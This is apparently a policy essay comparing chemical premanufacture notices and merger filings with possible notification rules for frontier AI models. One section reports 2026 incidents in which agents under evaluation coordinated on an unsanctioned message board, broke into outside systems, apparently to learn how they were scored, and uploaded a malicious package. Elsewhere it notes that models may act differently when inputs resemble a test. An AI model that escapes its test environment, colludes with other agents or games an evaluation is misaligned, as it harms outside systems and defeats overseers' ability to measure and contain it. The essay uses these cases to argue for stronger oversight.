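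SB 1047's drafters tried both approaches. The May 2024 version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations *or* with enough computing to match the performance of such a model in 2024, which would have included newer, more efficient models. The final version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations *and* at a cost of more than $100 million, which would have exempted more models as computing got cheaper.

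Measured capability is the more accurate trigger, at least for dangers with good tests. It would require a notice for a small model that can find and exploit software flaws, but might not for a huge model that can't. However, good tests are expensive to build and run, and developers can't run them until the model exists, so a developer may learn only late in a project that it has to file. The NSA's classified benchmark makes it even harder to predict whether a model will need a notice. A capability trigger also misses any danger the tests don't cover.

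Company size is the easiest trigger to apply, because a firm knows its revenue and an official can look it up, but it is also the least accurate. A start-up with rich investors and few customers can train a powerful model, while a large company can release a trivial one. Merger law uses company size more carefully, excusing small parties from filing for mid-sized deals but not for the biggest. An AI law could similarly exempt small developers whose models are just above the notification threshold, but no developer whose model is far above it.

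AI could also have a newness trigger like TSCA's. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes a definition that would cover models whose capabilities and risks regulators don't yet understand, and stop covering them once regulators do. This fits the purpose of requiring notice. But a model has no molecular structure to look up on a list, so someone would have to decide when it is familiar enough, either case by case or through another proxy.

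### Before training, inside the company or at release

*Certified Safe* would require developers to get a regulator's authorization before training, based on their planned computing, the model's expected capabilities and their security measures. Filing this early gives officials time to prepare and lets them ask how the company will protect the weights from theft, but they can't yet judge the model itself. Under the chemical and merger rules, companies file only once they have something definite, such as Marlow's molecule or Calder's deal.

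Requiring notice only at public release is the other extreme, and the incidents of summer 2026 show why that can be too late. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attackers seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

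*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins, as reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (CNN, August 2026) and *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (The Indian Express, September 2026).

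All of this harm came from the developers' own testing, not from customers, so a duty to file before public release would not have covered it. An AI law that copied TSCA's research exemption would also leave such testing uncovered. That exemption assumes that small amounts of a substance will stay under a qualified person's control, but a single AI evaluation ran 1,200 agents and its isolation failed.

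An earlier notice might not have prevented the break-ins either, because officials wouldn't learn from a filing about a model's abilities that a test network had an open connection to the internet. The notice would have helped only if it had also described how the company contained its tests, and if somebody had checked. For testing, conditions on the exemption may do more good than a waiting period. They could require isolation that an outsider has verified, a person able to stop the run, and a prompt report if anything gets out.

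Internal deployment goes beyond testing. A company may rely on a model to write its code, run its experiments and use its computers for months before any customer sees it. *Certified Safe* names unsanctioned internal use as one of the main challenges for its scheme, since outsiders would struggle to detect it. Requiring a wait before every internal use would also burden developers, who try out many experimental versions and discard most of them. A narrower duty could apply when a model above the capability line first gets lasting access to company systems. California's confidential summaries of internal risk come close to this, but they are periodic and don't delay anything.

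A limited preview comes next, and it is a practical time for review because the developer has a finished model and some evidence from real users, and can still withdraw access. TSCA has a comparable exemption for test marketing, though companies applied for it only 18 times from June 2016 to April 2025. If a law let the preview run while officials reviewed the model for general release, waiting would be less of a burden. But the preview's users would be exposed to a model that nobody outside the company had cleared, so the developer would need to notify officials before the preview began.

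### Why releasing weights is different

A developer can switch off a model on its own servers but can't recall published weights. While it hosts the model, it can also watch for misuse, close an account, add a filter, and deliver a fix to every user at once. People who download the weights can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, and the developer can't see what they do or make them install a correction.

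Officials have reason to treat the release of weights as a separate event, with its own notice, even if they have already reviewed the same model as a hosted service. While a model is only hosted, the developer can usually limit further harm. That control is incomplete, because shutting the model down won't undo a break-in it was already used for, and thieves who steal the weights can do whatever a downloader can.

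A good argument against applying this to every open model is that another set of weights adds little danger if equally capable ones are already public, while a delay would hold up researchers and small companies that depend on open models. The duty could therefore cover only weights more capable than those people can already download. This would be a kind of newness test, and officials would have to keep the comparison up to date.

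### Five releases, four triggers

Suppose Tarn AI, the invented developer with $2 billion in revenue, plans four releases:

- Tarn 4 is its new flagship, trained with 3 × 10^26 operations.
- Tarn 4.1 fixes formatting errors, using another 10^24 operations.
- Tarn 4 Mini is a distilled model, meaning a smaller one trained on the flagship's outputs. It used 2 × 10^25 operations of its own but still passes the capability line.
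- Tarn Researcher is the flagship with tools for running code and experiments. Only Tarn's staff will use it.

The fifth release comes from Sedge Labs, a fictional start-up with $40 million in revenue. Sedge will publish the weights of a model that it trained efficiently with 6 × 10^25 operations. The model also passes the capability line.

The table applies a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, a capability test for serious cyber or biological danger, and a revenue threshold of $500 million. The last column assumes that officials have reviewed Tarn 4 as a hosted chatbot and require a new notice if anyone gives it tools to run code or publishes its weights.

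| Release | Compute | Capability | Developer size | New use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarn 4, flagship | Notice | Notice | Notice | Not applicable: first review |
| Tarn 4.1, minor update | Notice if the flagship's training counts | Notice | Notice | No notice |
| Tarn 4 Mini, distilled | No notice | Notice | Notice | No notice, unless the rule covers distilled models |
| Tarn Researcher, internal | Notice only if internal use counts | Notice only if internal use counts | Notice only if internal use counts | Notice, if the rule covers internal use |
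| Sedge's open weights | No notice | Notice | No notice | No notice: no earlier review |

If the flagship's training counts, the compute and size triggers both require a notice for the formatting fix. Neither requires one for the release of Sedge's weights, the only release that cannot be reversed. The capability test covers Sedge but also requires a notice for the formatting fix, for which an exemption modeled on the polymer rule would help. Whether Tarn Researcher needs a notice depends less on the choice of trigger than on whether the law counts internal use at all.

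A workable law would probably use the triggers in sequence. Planned compute could trigger a short early filing, as it does in the EU, and measured capability could then determine which models need a full notice before the first preview or lasting internal use. Sedge's training run is too small to require the early filing. To cover Sedge, the law would have to require developers below the compute threshold to test their models before publishing the weights, which would add costs for many small companies whose models turn out to be harmless.

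## What should the notice contain when only the filer has the evidence?

The chemical and merger laws use different methods to obtain what only the filer knows. A chemical company must give the EPA whatever test data it has, and the agency's scientists estimate the rest. Merging companies fill in a fairly short form and attach documents their executives used to decide on the deal. Officials then demand much more from the few companies whose deals worry them.

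### Chemical notices without tests

A PMN doesn't have to include any particular test. If nobody has tested Marlow Resins' hardening agent, the notice can be complete without any toxicity results.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in *Chemical Regulation* (2005) that the EPA estimated most premanufacture notices (PMNs) contained no test data of any kind and only about 15% contained health or safety data. GAO repeated the 15% figure to Congress in 2009 and added that the EPA did not often use its power to obtain more information. Both accounts predate the 2016 amendments to the law, which changed what the EPA must do about a notice with too little information but did not add a standard set of tests.

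Much of the rest of a PMN consists of the company's estimates of how much of the chemical it will make, who will use it and how much will escape. GAO pointed out that these estimates can change substantially once production begins, and that the company doesn't have to correct them unless the EPA has issued a significant new use rule.

To fill gaps in the test data, EPA scientists look for an analogue, an already-tested chemical with a similar molecular structure. If Marlow's hardening agent closely resembled two older hardeners that damage the lungs when inhaled, the scientists would treat lung damage as a likely hazard of the new product too. They also use computer models built on such comparisons to predict properties like how quickly a substance breaks down in the environment.

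These predictions vary in accuracy. In 1993 the EPA and the European Union compared the EPA's predictions with test data companies had submitted under European rules. The EPA's methods were good at identifying substances that break down slowly but worse at identifying those that break down readily, partly because the EPA's model predicted a different kind of breakdown from the one the European test measured. A 2001 study by PPG Industries, a chemical company, checked predictions of how toxic certain polymers would be to aquatic life. The predictions were highly accurate for rainbow trout, but about a quarter of those for algae growth were wrong.

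EPA officials told GAO that nobody had validated the models' overall accuracy for regulatory purposes. They defended the models as a way to pick out chemicals for closer study and believed, based on limited validation studies, that the models were more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a hazard. Whether the officials were right mattered because only about 20% of PMNs went on to a full review after the first screening.

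The method is weakest for health effects when no suitable analogue exists. A truly novel molecule may have no tested analogues, and these are the molecules officials have the most to learn about.

### Why a company might prefer not to know

If a company must submit the test results it has but doesn't have to run any tests, it can be better off not testing. GAO reported that some tests take more than a year and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Suppose an inhalation study would cost Marlow $300,000. A bad result would have to go into the notice and would probably lead to restrictions. A good result might persuade the EPA not to restrict the chemical, but if the agency would have cleared it anyway, Marlow would have spent the money for nothing. Since about four in five notices needed no full review, filing without the study would often have been the sensible choice.

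The 2016 amendments weakened this incentive by letting the EPA restrict a chemical for lack of information alone. Marlow therefore risks an order if it files without data and the EPA decides that its analogues and models can't answer the question. A company that expects favorable results from the models still has little reason to test its chemical.

Congress could require a basic set of tests with every notice. The main objection is that companies would abandon chemicals that will never earn enough to pay for the tests, including harmless ones and some that might have replaced more harmful ones. GAO's evidence partly supports this objection. By 2005 companies had submitted notices for 32,000 chemicals and withdrawn the notices for more than 1,600 of them, sometimes after the EPA said it planned to require testing or other controls. EPA officials said companies often gave up when a chemical's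 market was uncertain and the agency asked for test data. Industry representatives said some chemicals sell for only a short time, so companies have to decide quickly whether to make them.

But the withdrawals are hard to interpret. Some companies may have dropped a safe product because they couldn't afford to prove it was safe, and others may have expected the tests to show harm. Nobody ran the tests, so we can't tell how many of the 1,600 withdrawals happened for each reason.

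The EPA's practical compromise has been to let companies test later. By 2005 it had issued orders for more than 1,200 chemicals that required workplace controls, toxicity testing once production reached a certain volume, or both. The agency could not order testing directly under section 5 as it then stood, but it could restrict production until it received the data. Under Marlow's order, the company does its inhalation study once it has sales to cover the cost, but before large numbers of painters start using the product.

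### Documents written for the board

Merging companies also have to supply facts about themselves. According to the *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas, the first HSR form, from 1978, required companies to report their identities, what the buyer would acquire, revenue by industry and product, the places where both companies did business, and the buyer's earlier acquisitions in the same industry. They also had to attach financial reports and "studies or analyses of the acquisition."

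Antitrust lawyers call the most important of these attachments "4(c) documents," after their place on the form. They are analyses prepared by or for a company's officers or directors to evaluate the deal that discuss matters such as competitors, market shares or potential sales growth. At Calder Foods, they might include a presentation to the board stating that Northfield is the only other supermarket in a dozen towns and that Calder could stop matching Northfield's prices once it owned both chains.

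A document like that is useful because its author wasn't writing for the FTC. Calder's directors needed an accurate picture of Northfield before they spent $900 million on it, and a presentation designed to mislead officials would have misled them too. Staging a whole set of such documents would also be hard, because executives, bankers and consultants write them over several months, often before anyone has started on the filing. The documents already exist, so the companies only have to find and copy them.

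These documents aren't perfect evidence. A banker who wants the deal to happen may exaggerate how much market power it would bring, and lawyers warn their clients to write carefully. Some companies withhold or alter documents, though they can be penalized for it. But a statement that Calder's executives relied on when deciding what to pay probably deserves more weight than one that Calder's lawyers wrote later to explain the deal to the government.

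### A short form for everyone and a long one for a few

The first HSR filing only has to give officials enough information to decide whether to issue a Second Request. It doesn't have to prove that the merger is harmful. In fiscal year 2025, the FTC issued 20 Second Requests and the Justice Department issued 21, or about 2% of the 1,944 reported deals, according to figures from the agencies' annual report quoted on Mondaq.

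This division saves companies a lot of money. The old form took an average of 37 hours to complete, which costs about $21,600 at the hourly rate the government used for executives and lawyers. The American Bar Association estimated in 2014 that complying with a Second Request cost $4.3 million on average. That is about 200 times the cost of the form, and a Second Request also causes delay. At that price, 41 Second Requests would cost companies $176 million. Demanding the same material for all 1,944 deals would cost them $8.4 billion and give officials far more to read.

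The saving depends on officials choosing the right deals to investigate from little information. Before committing to a full Second Request, they can ask the companies to provide more information voluntarily during the first waiting period. In July 2026 the Justice Department also resumed what it calls targeted Second Requests. Steptoe's *A First and a Half Request* explains that companies can agree to first hand over the material that officials think could resolve the case. The department may then close the investigation, narrow its request or insist on full compliance. For Calder, officials might start with prices in the dozen towns where the two chains compete and leave the rest of the company's records for later.

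### The longer merger form and the court

The FTC came to believe the first form was too short, and in June 2023 it proposed 34 new categories of information. Lina Khan, then its chair, called this the first "top-to-bottom review" of the form since Congress passed the HSR Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review*. The FTC argued that company structures and investment strategies had changed so much that officials sometimes couldn't tell who would make competitive decisions after a merger.

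Hundreds of commenters urged the agency to withdraw or rewrite the proposal. The agency adopted a shorter version, with about 20 new categories, on October 10, 2024, and the new form took effect on February 10, 2025. Some of the additions were existing documents, including those held by the "supervisory deal team lead," who runs the deal but might not be an officer or director. Others were explanations that companies had to write for the agencies, including, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2026), the reasons for the deal, the products on which the companies compete and the supply relationships between them. These explanations are less candid than board papers, but they can save officials time by showing them which markets to examine.

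The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three other business groups sued in January 2025. On February 12, 2026, Judge Jeremy Kernodle ruled for them in *Chamber of Commerce v. FTC* and vacated the new form, so it no longer had legal effect for anyone.

The case depended on how to read a phrase in the HSR Act, which directs the FTC to require the information that is "necessary and appropriate" for deciding whether a deal may break the antitrust laws. The FTC argued that this phrase gave it broad discretion and did not require it to weigh costs against benefits. Kernodle disagreed, relying on two earlier cases. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court had held that a similar phrase in a law on power plant emissions required at least some attention to cost. In 2023 the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court above Kernodle's, had struck down a rule requiring GPS trackers on fishing boats because the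 trackers cost $3,000 each and gave officials almost no new information. Kernodle concluded from these cases that the benefits of the longer form had to "reasonably outweigh" its costs.

The government estimated that the new form would take 105 hours on average, 68 more than before. At $583 an hour, that added $39,644 to each filing. Companies made 3,515 filings in fiscal year 2023, so the total was about $139.3 million a year. The Chamber thought the real cost was much higher, but Kernodle used the government's figure and still found the benefits too small.

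The FTC claimed two main benefits, the first being that the new form would catch harmful mergers that officials would otherwise miss. Its lawyer could not name any illegal merger in 46 years that the form would have prevented. The agency cited a study, written partly by its own economists, of hospital mergers that had raised prices after going through review. But officials had issued Second Requests in those cases, so they had already spotted the problem using the old form. They had failed to stop the mergers for other reasons, such as a lack of resources or weak evidence.

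The other claimed benefit was saving officials time. Kernodle noted that about 92% of deals need no investigation, so most companies would pay to provide information the agencies would hardly use. He also faulted the FTC for not properly explaining why it had rejected cheaper options, such as voluntary requests and narrower Second Requests.

A rough calculation supports him on the second benefit. At $4.3 million each, about 32 Second Requests cost $139.3 million. The agencies issued 41 in fiscal year 2025, so the longer form would have had to prevent more than three-quarters of them to pay for itself through this benefit alone. The comparison uses 2014 prices for the Second Requests and leaves out the time of officials and of the customers and competitors they interview. It also leaves out the first benefit, which could be much larger. A single merger that cost consumers an extra $139.3 million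 a year through higher prices would match the longer form's cost to all filers combined.

It's harder to say whether Kernodle asked for too much evidence of such mergers. The FTC called the demand for a past example "insanely lofty," and its appeal rests partly on that point, according to WilmerHale's *A Very Merry [Un]birthday to the New HSR Form* (2026). Officials rarely learn much about a deal they have let through, so the mistakes a better form would prevent are the ones least likely to appear in their files. But the FTC said it had compared past filings and found missing information that would have changed its decisions, though it didn't identify the deals or the information. If it had kept a proper record of those cases, it could have given the court evidence to weigh.

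Critics also object that the cost falls more heavily on small deals. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research center in Oregon, has said that the burden would work as "a regressive tax on mergers," because a small deal requires much of the same paperwork as a large one. That is right, but an extra $39,644 is only about 0.03% of the value of the smallest deal that companies have to report. Kelley Drye's *Premerger Notification Rule Gets Stay of Execution* (2026), a commentary hostile to the new form, suggests broadening the definition of 4(c) documents instead, which would give officials more of the evidence that companies have already written for themselves.

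On March 19, 2026, the Fifth Circuit refused to suspend Kernodle's ruling during the appeal, and the old form returned. Companies may still use the longer one. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Old HSR Form is Back (For Now)* (2026) suggests that some will, because they have nearly finished it or because they would rather explain a competitive overlap at the start.

The FTC still considers the old form insufficient. In the *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (FTC, 2026), it and the Justice Department ask for the evidence Kernodle found missing, namely examples of potentially harmful deals that escaped closer review under the old form. They also ask which items companies don't normally compile when they evaluate a deal, and how much time AI tools save in preparing a filing. If the tools save a lot, the 105-hour estimate may already be out of date.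 The request drew more than 50 comments, according to Haynes Boone's *HSR Update Status Quo While Agencies Consider New Premerger Rules* (2026).

In May the FTC asked to pause its appeal while it considered a new rule. The Fifth Circuit's order in *Chamber of Commerce v. FTC* (2026) stayed the case through December 31, 2026, with progress reports every 60 days. The FTC said it aimed to publish any proposal by the end of the year, but none seems to have appeared by early December. In *Pre-2025 HSR rules to stay in place for now* (2026), DLA Piper expected the old form to remain in use into 2027 even if the FTC met its target, because the public must have time to comment on a proposed rule before it takes effect.

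### What an AI developer could hand over

A frontier AI developer has technical data, as a chemical company does, and internal documents about a major decision, as merging companies do. It can also give officials access to the product itself, which they can start testing the same day. Officials can't test a merger before it happens, and some toxicity tests take longer than the EPA's entire review.

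**Test results.** If the law required only existing data, as the PMN does, a developer that suspected its model could help someone make a biological weapon would have a reason not to check. The law should therefore name a minimum set of tests for the dangers that justify the notice, and require developers to submit any other relevant results they have.

The objection about low-value products is weaker here, at least for large developers. If the minimum tests cost $2 million, that would be 0.1% of Tarn AI's annual revenue but 5% of Sedge Labs', which is a reason for the government to run or pay for small developers' tests. Delaying the tests until a model has many users, as the EPA delays tests until a chemical reaches a certain production volume, would be a poor solution because a single user can do great harm.

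Officials also need to know how the developer ran each test. Suppose a model breaks into a protected computer in 2% of attempts. A developer that tried once would probably report a failure, but one that tried 100 times would have about an 87% chance of at least one success, if the attempts were independent. So the notice should give the number of attempts, along with the tools the model had, whether its safeguards were on, and which version the developer tested.

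Developers should submit reassuring results too. EPA officials told GAO that studies showing a chemical to be harmless would help them improve their predictions. AI officials could likewise build a record of earlier models and compare each new model with the most similar earlier one. This should work fairly well for a minor update like Tarn 4.1, but less well for a new flagship, which may be able to do things that no earlier model could, just as a novel molecule may have no good analogue.

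The closest equivalent of a 4(c) document is the safety memo that a developer's executives read before deciding whether to release a model. It might say that the safeguards are ready, or that the safety team wanted another month and didn't get it. The law could cover any document that assesses a model's dangers, safeguards or readiness and was prepared for the people who approve its release.

This borrowing has two weaknesses. A board is unlikely to approve a $900 million purchase without a written analysis, but executives could approve a model in a meeting and write nothing down. Staff who know that officials will read their memos may also become less frank, which would harm the company's own safety work. A law could address the first problem by requiring a short signed record of each release decision, including any objections. The second is harder to solve. The HSR form has required deal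 analyses since 1978, and every large company knows about the rule. The analyses still seem to be useful, because lawyers who opposed the longer form proposed relying on them more. However, safety researchers may react to such a rule differently from bankers.

A developer usually finds problems that it can't fully fix before release. The notice should list the serious ones, such as a way around a safeguard or an attempt by the model to leave its test environment, so that officials don't have to rediscover them. It should also explain what the developer did about each.

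The developer should describe the safeguards it relies on, who tried to break them and how often they succeeded. It should also state how it will release the model, to whom and with what tools. Unlike most forecasts in a chemical premanufacture notice (PMN), these statements should bind the developer, so that a significant new use would need a new notice.

With access to the model, officials can check the developer's results and try things it didn't think of. They need the version that the developer plans to release, because a test of an earlier one may miss a late change. For serious dangers, they also need a version without safeguards, to see what the model could do if someone removed them. A model may behave differently when its inputs resemble a test, which makes the results harder to interpret. Officials also still need the documents, because they can't learn from testing the model what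 happened during training or what worried the developer's staff.

### A two-tier AI form

The HSR approach would let officials collect a modest amount of information about every covered model and much more about a few. Every notice would include the first tier below, and officials would request material from the second only when they had a reason.

| Field | First tier: every notice | Second tier: on request |
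|---|---|---|
| Model | Version, training compute, planned release date, closest earlier model | What changed in training since the earlier model |
| Planned use | Users, tools, and whether the developer will host the model or publish its weights | Evidence that the developer can enforce the limits it describes |
| Tests | Results of the minimum set and how the developer ran it; summary of other relevant tests | Full records, including unfinished tests; new tests that officials specify |
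| Executive documents | Papers that decision-makers used, and the signed release decision | Earlier drafts and internal messages about disputed points |
| Known failures | Serious failures and what the developer did about them | Underlying records and interviews with staff |
| Safeguards | What they are and how well they held up when people tried to break them | Technical details and further attempts to break them |
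| Access | The version planned for release | A version without safeguards, with tools and enough computing for many attempts |

Officials could open the second tier if a result came close to a danger threshold, if a required test was missing, or if the developer's documents contradicted its summary. Their first demand could focus on the question most likely to settle the matter, as the Justice Department's targeted requests do.

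The first tier seems justified in being heavier than the old HSR form. A short merger form makes sense because officials know from decades of filings that about 92% of deals need no investigation. Nobody has a comparable figure for frontier models. Developers would also submit far fewer notices than the thousands of merger filings made each year, and most notices would come from companies that can afford the work. More than 2% of the models would probably need a second look, at least in the early years.

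The HSR dispute also bears on how Congress should write the law. If Congress told an agency to collect whatever was "necessary and appropriate," a developer could use Kernodle's reasoning to challenge each field, and a new agency would have no record to defend itself with. Congress could avoid some of these challenges by putting the first-tier fields in the statute and letting the agency revise them by rule. From its first day, the agency should log each time a missing item would have changed a decision and each time a required item proved useless. It could then use the log to justify additions to the form in court, and to remove items without waiting for a lawsuit.

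Suppose Tarn AI files a first-tier notice for Tarn 4, its new flagship. According to the summary, the model failed every biological test. But according to the memo to Tarn's executives, the team ran those tests without web search, which customers will have. Officials can address this without all of Tarn's records. They ask for the biological test logs and a version of the model with search switched on, and run the tests again.

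## How long should review take, and what may stop the clock?

Officials might need only a week to rerun Tarn's biological tests, but they can't start until somebody is free. The length of a review therefore depends on the agency's workload as well as the legal deadline. The EPA has 90 days to review a new chemical but usually takes far longer. The antitrust agencies have 30 days for a first look at a merger and let nearly every deal proceed at that point, but the few they investigate closely take most of a year.

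### Ninety days on paper

GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025) divides the EPA's TSCA review into 13 steps, and the 90-day clock starts only after staff have screened a company's notice and accepted it as complete. The screening should take one to three days, but one manufacturer told GAO that it had spent six weeks fixing technical errors in the EPA's filing system before the agency accepted its notice.

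The law lets the EPA extend the review for good cause, up to a total of 180 days. The agency must publish its reasons in the Federal Register, and a court can review the decision. According to GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), the EPA had used this power only once since 2016, and that was because of a government shutdown.

EPA regulations let a company voluntarily stop the review clock for a set period, and the agency obtained such suspensions in almost every late case. A chemical can therefore spend two years in review and still legally be on time, so EPA officials don't consider these deadlines missed. When they searched six years of records for late decisions without a suspension, they found 22, which they said were probably data-entry errors.

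A company can refuse a suspension but has little to gain. It can't start production without a finding, and officials could issue a restrictive order if they had to decide immediately on limited data. Some companies want the extra time, for example to finish a study that might help their case. The agency's records of consent don't distinguish these companies from those that felt they had no choice.

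GAO avoided this problem by counting calendar days from receipt to completion, including suspensions. By that measure, the EPA typically met the 90 days less than 10% of the time in the PMN reviews it completed from 2017 through 2022.

| Year of completion | 90 days or less | 91 to 180 days | 181 days or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7% | 40% | 53% |
| 2018 | 3% | 8% | 89% |
| 2019 | 14% | 17% | 69% |
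| 2020 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| 2021 | 6% | 24% | 71% |
| 2022, to mid-May | 0% | 10% | 90% |

The table probably makes the agency look faster than it was, because it leaves out unfinished reviews. A tenth of the PMNs that arrived in 2018 were still under review in May 2022.

The EPA did much better with genetically modified microorganisms, which have their own type of notice and a different review process. In 2021, it finished 97% of those reviews within 90 days. There were only 32, and all ended without restrictions, so they were probably easier cases. Still, the agency could meet the same deadline when it had few filings and most raised no serious concern.

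More recent figures show little improvement. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that the EPA had 571 submissions waiting on June 1, 2026, down from 584 in January. That count seems to include exemption applications, such as those for low-volume chemicals, which the agency is supposed to decide in 30 days and also decides late. The EPA's own total, counted the same way, was 564 in April 2025, 14 months earlier.

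The May 28, 2026 version of the American Chemistry Council's *New Chemicals Analysis* lists 446 new chemicals under review, and a later version lists 453. Of the 446, 409 had waited more than 90 days and 307 had waited a year or longer. The council represents chemical manufacturers and campaigns for faster reviews, but it takes the numbers from public EPA data.

These industry figures count only notices still waiting for a decision, so they overrepresent slow cases. A notice that the EPA decides in two months appears in two monthly counts, while one that takes three years appears in 36. The figures therefore don't show that 69% of new filings take a year.

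### How long is the queue?

Little's law, from queueing theory, gives a better estimate. In a steady queue, the average wait in years equals the number of cases in the queue divided by the number that leave each year.

On April 1, 2025, the EPA had 427 notices pending, not counting exemption applications. It completed 216 in fiscal year 2024. At that rate, completing the pending notices would take about two years.

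The estimated wait depends somewhat on which notices are counted. Excluding the 34 notices that companies withdrew from the 216 completions raises it to 2.3 years. Of the pending notices, 136 were waiting for the company to send information or sign an order. The 291 waiting for the EPA amounted to about 16 months of work.

In fiscal 2024 the EPA received 192 notices and completed 216, so its backlog shrank by 24. If the agency decided 192 notices a year in 90 days each, it would have only about 47 pending at any time. At 24 a year, reducing the backlog from 427 to 47 would take nearly 16 years.

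The agency hasn't even kept up that pace. In the first half of fiscal 2025 it received 84 notices and completed 72. Bergeson & Campbell, a law firm that uses a narrower count, reports that completions fell from 165 in fiscal 2024 to 135 in fiscal 2025.

The firm also sees a promising sign in the 18 PMNs that the EPA both received and decided in fiscal 2025, which took less than six months on average. That average is limited evidence because it excludes notices still under review when the year ended, so it favors fast cases. A fairer test will be the average for all notices received in fiscal 2025, once the EPA has decided them.

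### Too few people, too much rework or poor management?

The EPA blames a lack of staff and money. Before 2016 it made formal findings on about a fifth of new chemicals. It now has to make one on every notice, which it describes as a roughly fivefold increase in workload. Its toxics office had the equivalent of 305 full-time employees in fiscal 2022, but it thought it needed 374.

The shortage was worst among specialists. In June 2022 the New Chemicals Division had two human health assessors, although officials cannot judge a chemical's risk without a health assessment. Hiring more chemists or engineers would not have helped much while every case had to go through those two assessors. The EPA planned to raise the number to about 11, but new assessors need long training, and the senior staff who train them have less time for their own cases.

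Headcount can't be the whole explanation, though. The toxics office had about 300 full-time staff in July 2018, almost the same as in 2022, but it completed 262 notices in fiscal 2018 and 147 in fiscal 2022, while the number arriving fell from 413 to 229. Part of the reason is that the 2016 law also set deadlines for reviewing chemicals already on the market, and a reorganization in October 2020 permanently moved about 15% of the new-chemical reviewers to that task.

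Another part is rework. Reviewers often have to redo their risk assessment when a company sends missing or better information late. The EPA examined 94 such cases and found that this could happen several times in one review, which added months. From October 2024 through March 2025, 80 of the 258 assessments the agency completed (31%) were rework.

Rework can also make an agency look more productive than it is. As a sign of progress, the EPA told GAO that it had completed 56 risk assessments in December 2024, up from 32 in November. The EPA's monthly statistics show that 35 of the 56 were rework and 14 were for exemptions. Only seven were first assessments of full notices, down from 16 in November.

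Companies and officials share the blame for rework. An environmental group told GAO that reviews would go faster if companies sent complete information at the start. Manufacturers suggested that they often don't know what information is required, and 12 of the 19 that GAO interviewed for its 2025 audit wanted clearer requirements or a clearer process. But 14 of the 19 had not asked for the optional meeting before filing, where EPA staff could have answered their questions. Eight of those 14 thought they or their consultants had enough experience to skip it.

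GAO puts more weight on management than the EPA does. Its 2025 audit compared the New Chemicals Division with 13 recommended practices for running a federal program and found that the division did not follow seven, including all of those for gathering and using evidence about its own performance. The earlier audit found that Congress had let the EPA's chemical safety office hire up to 25 people outside the usual civil service rules, but that the office hired nobody this way in fiscal 2022 because it hadn't finished the required administrative steps. In response to that audit, the EPA argued that GAO had overstated the effect of workforce planning and that inadequate budgets mattered more.

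Neither audit measured how many days each cause added, so nobody can rank the causes with confidence, though the evidence for rework is the most concrete. Better management would not replace missing toxicologists, but an office that doesn't know how its staff spend their time will struggle to tell Congress how many toxicologists it needs. The staffing problem may soon get worse. According to Beveridge & Diamond, the EPA's budget request for fiscal 2027 would cut the equivalent of 61.2 full-time employees from its TSCA work.

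Delay can do harm beyond lost sales. Sixteen of the 19 manufacturers reported delays, and six said that these gave existing chemicals an advantage over new ones. If the new chemical is safer than the one it would replace, a slow review prolongs the exposure that TSCA is meant to reduce. The head of the EPA's chemical safety office acknowledged at a 2022 hearing that this sometimes happens. The environmental group answered that Congress wanted a thorough evaluation and that speed is the wrong measure of it. That is a fair reply to a demand for hasty decisions, but notices at the EPA spend much of the delay waiting in a queue, with nobody evaluating them.

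### Thirty days, more or less

Merger officials have a third of the time that chemical reviewers have, and far more filings. They cope by deciding quickly which deals to leave alone. Only 2.1% of deals drew a Second Request in fiscal 2025.

Companies can ask for early termination, which ends the 30-day waiting period as soon as officials are satisfied. The agencies suspended the practice in February 2021 and restored it four years later. American Action Forum's *HSR Report Showed Early Terminations Are (Almost) Back* (2026) reports that the agencies granted 29% of requests in fiscal 2025, against a usual range of 73% to 81%. That fiscal year began in October 2024, so the agencies granted none for roughly the first four months. If requests arrived evenly, the rate after the practice resumed was around 45%, still well below normal.

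For four years, then, companies with harmless deals had to wait out the whole period. This was inconvenient, but they knew when the wait would end, so a bank could commit to financing a deal for 30 days. The EPA's open-ended reviews are harder to plan around, because a customer waiting for Marlow's hardening agent can't be sure which year it will arrive.

Officials sometimes need a little more than 30 days to settle a question that doesn't justify a Second Request. The buyer can then withdraw its filing and submit it again within two business days, which starts a new 30-day period. FTC rules allow this once without a second fee. Calder might refile if its lawyers think another month of talks about a dozen towns will satisfy the FTC, since refiling is cheaper than a Second Request, which might cost millions of dollars. If the lawyers are wrong, Calder will get the Second Request anyway, a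 month later.

After a Second Request, the agency and the merging companies usually sign a timing agreement, in which the companies promise to wait longer than the law requires. This resembles a TSCA suspension, and companies agree to it for a similar reason, because an agency that runs out of time may sue to be safe. But merging companies have a stronger position than chemical makers, since they can refuse to sign, comply with the Second Request, and force the agency to either sue or let the merger close.

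Akin Gump's *Transparency In Merger Enforcement* (2026) reports that these investigations averaged 9.1 months in the first half of 2026, down from a peak of 13.1 months in the third quarter of 2025. The Justice Department averaged 8.0 months and the FTC 10.4. Before 2015, the average was regularly under eight months.

The law firm credits the Trump administration's efforts to speed up reviews, including wider use of a "quick look" at the FTC. The Justice Department's targeted Second Requests, which come with a model timing agreement, resumed too late to affect these figures. The firm's breakdown of outcomes covers just 16 investigations, so a few long cases could move the average a good deal. The figures also cover only investigations that became public. The firm appears to count from the announcement or signing of a deal, so some of the 9.1 months is time the companies spent preparing their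 filings and collecting documents. The count stops when the agency decides whether to sue, so it excludes time in court.

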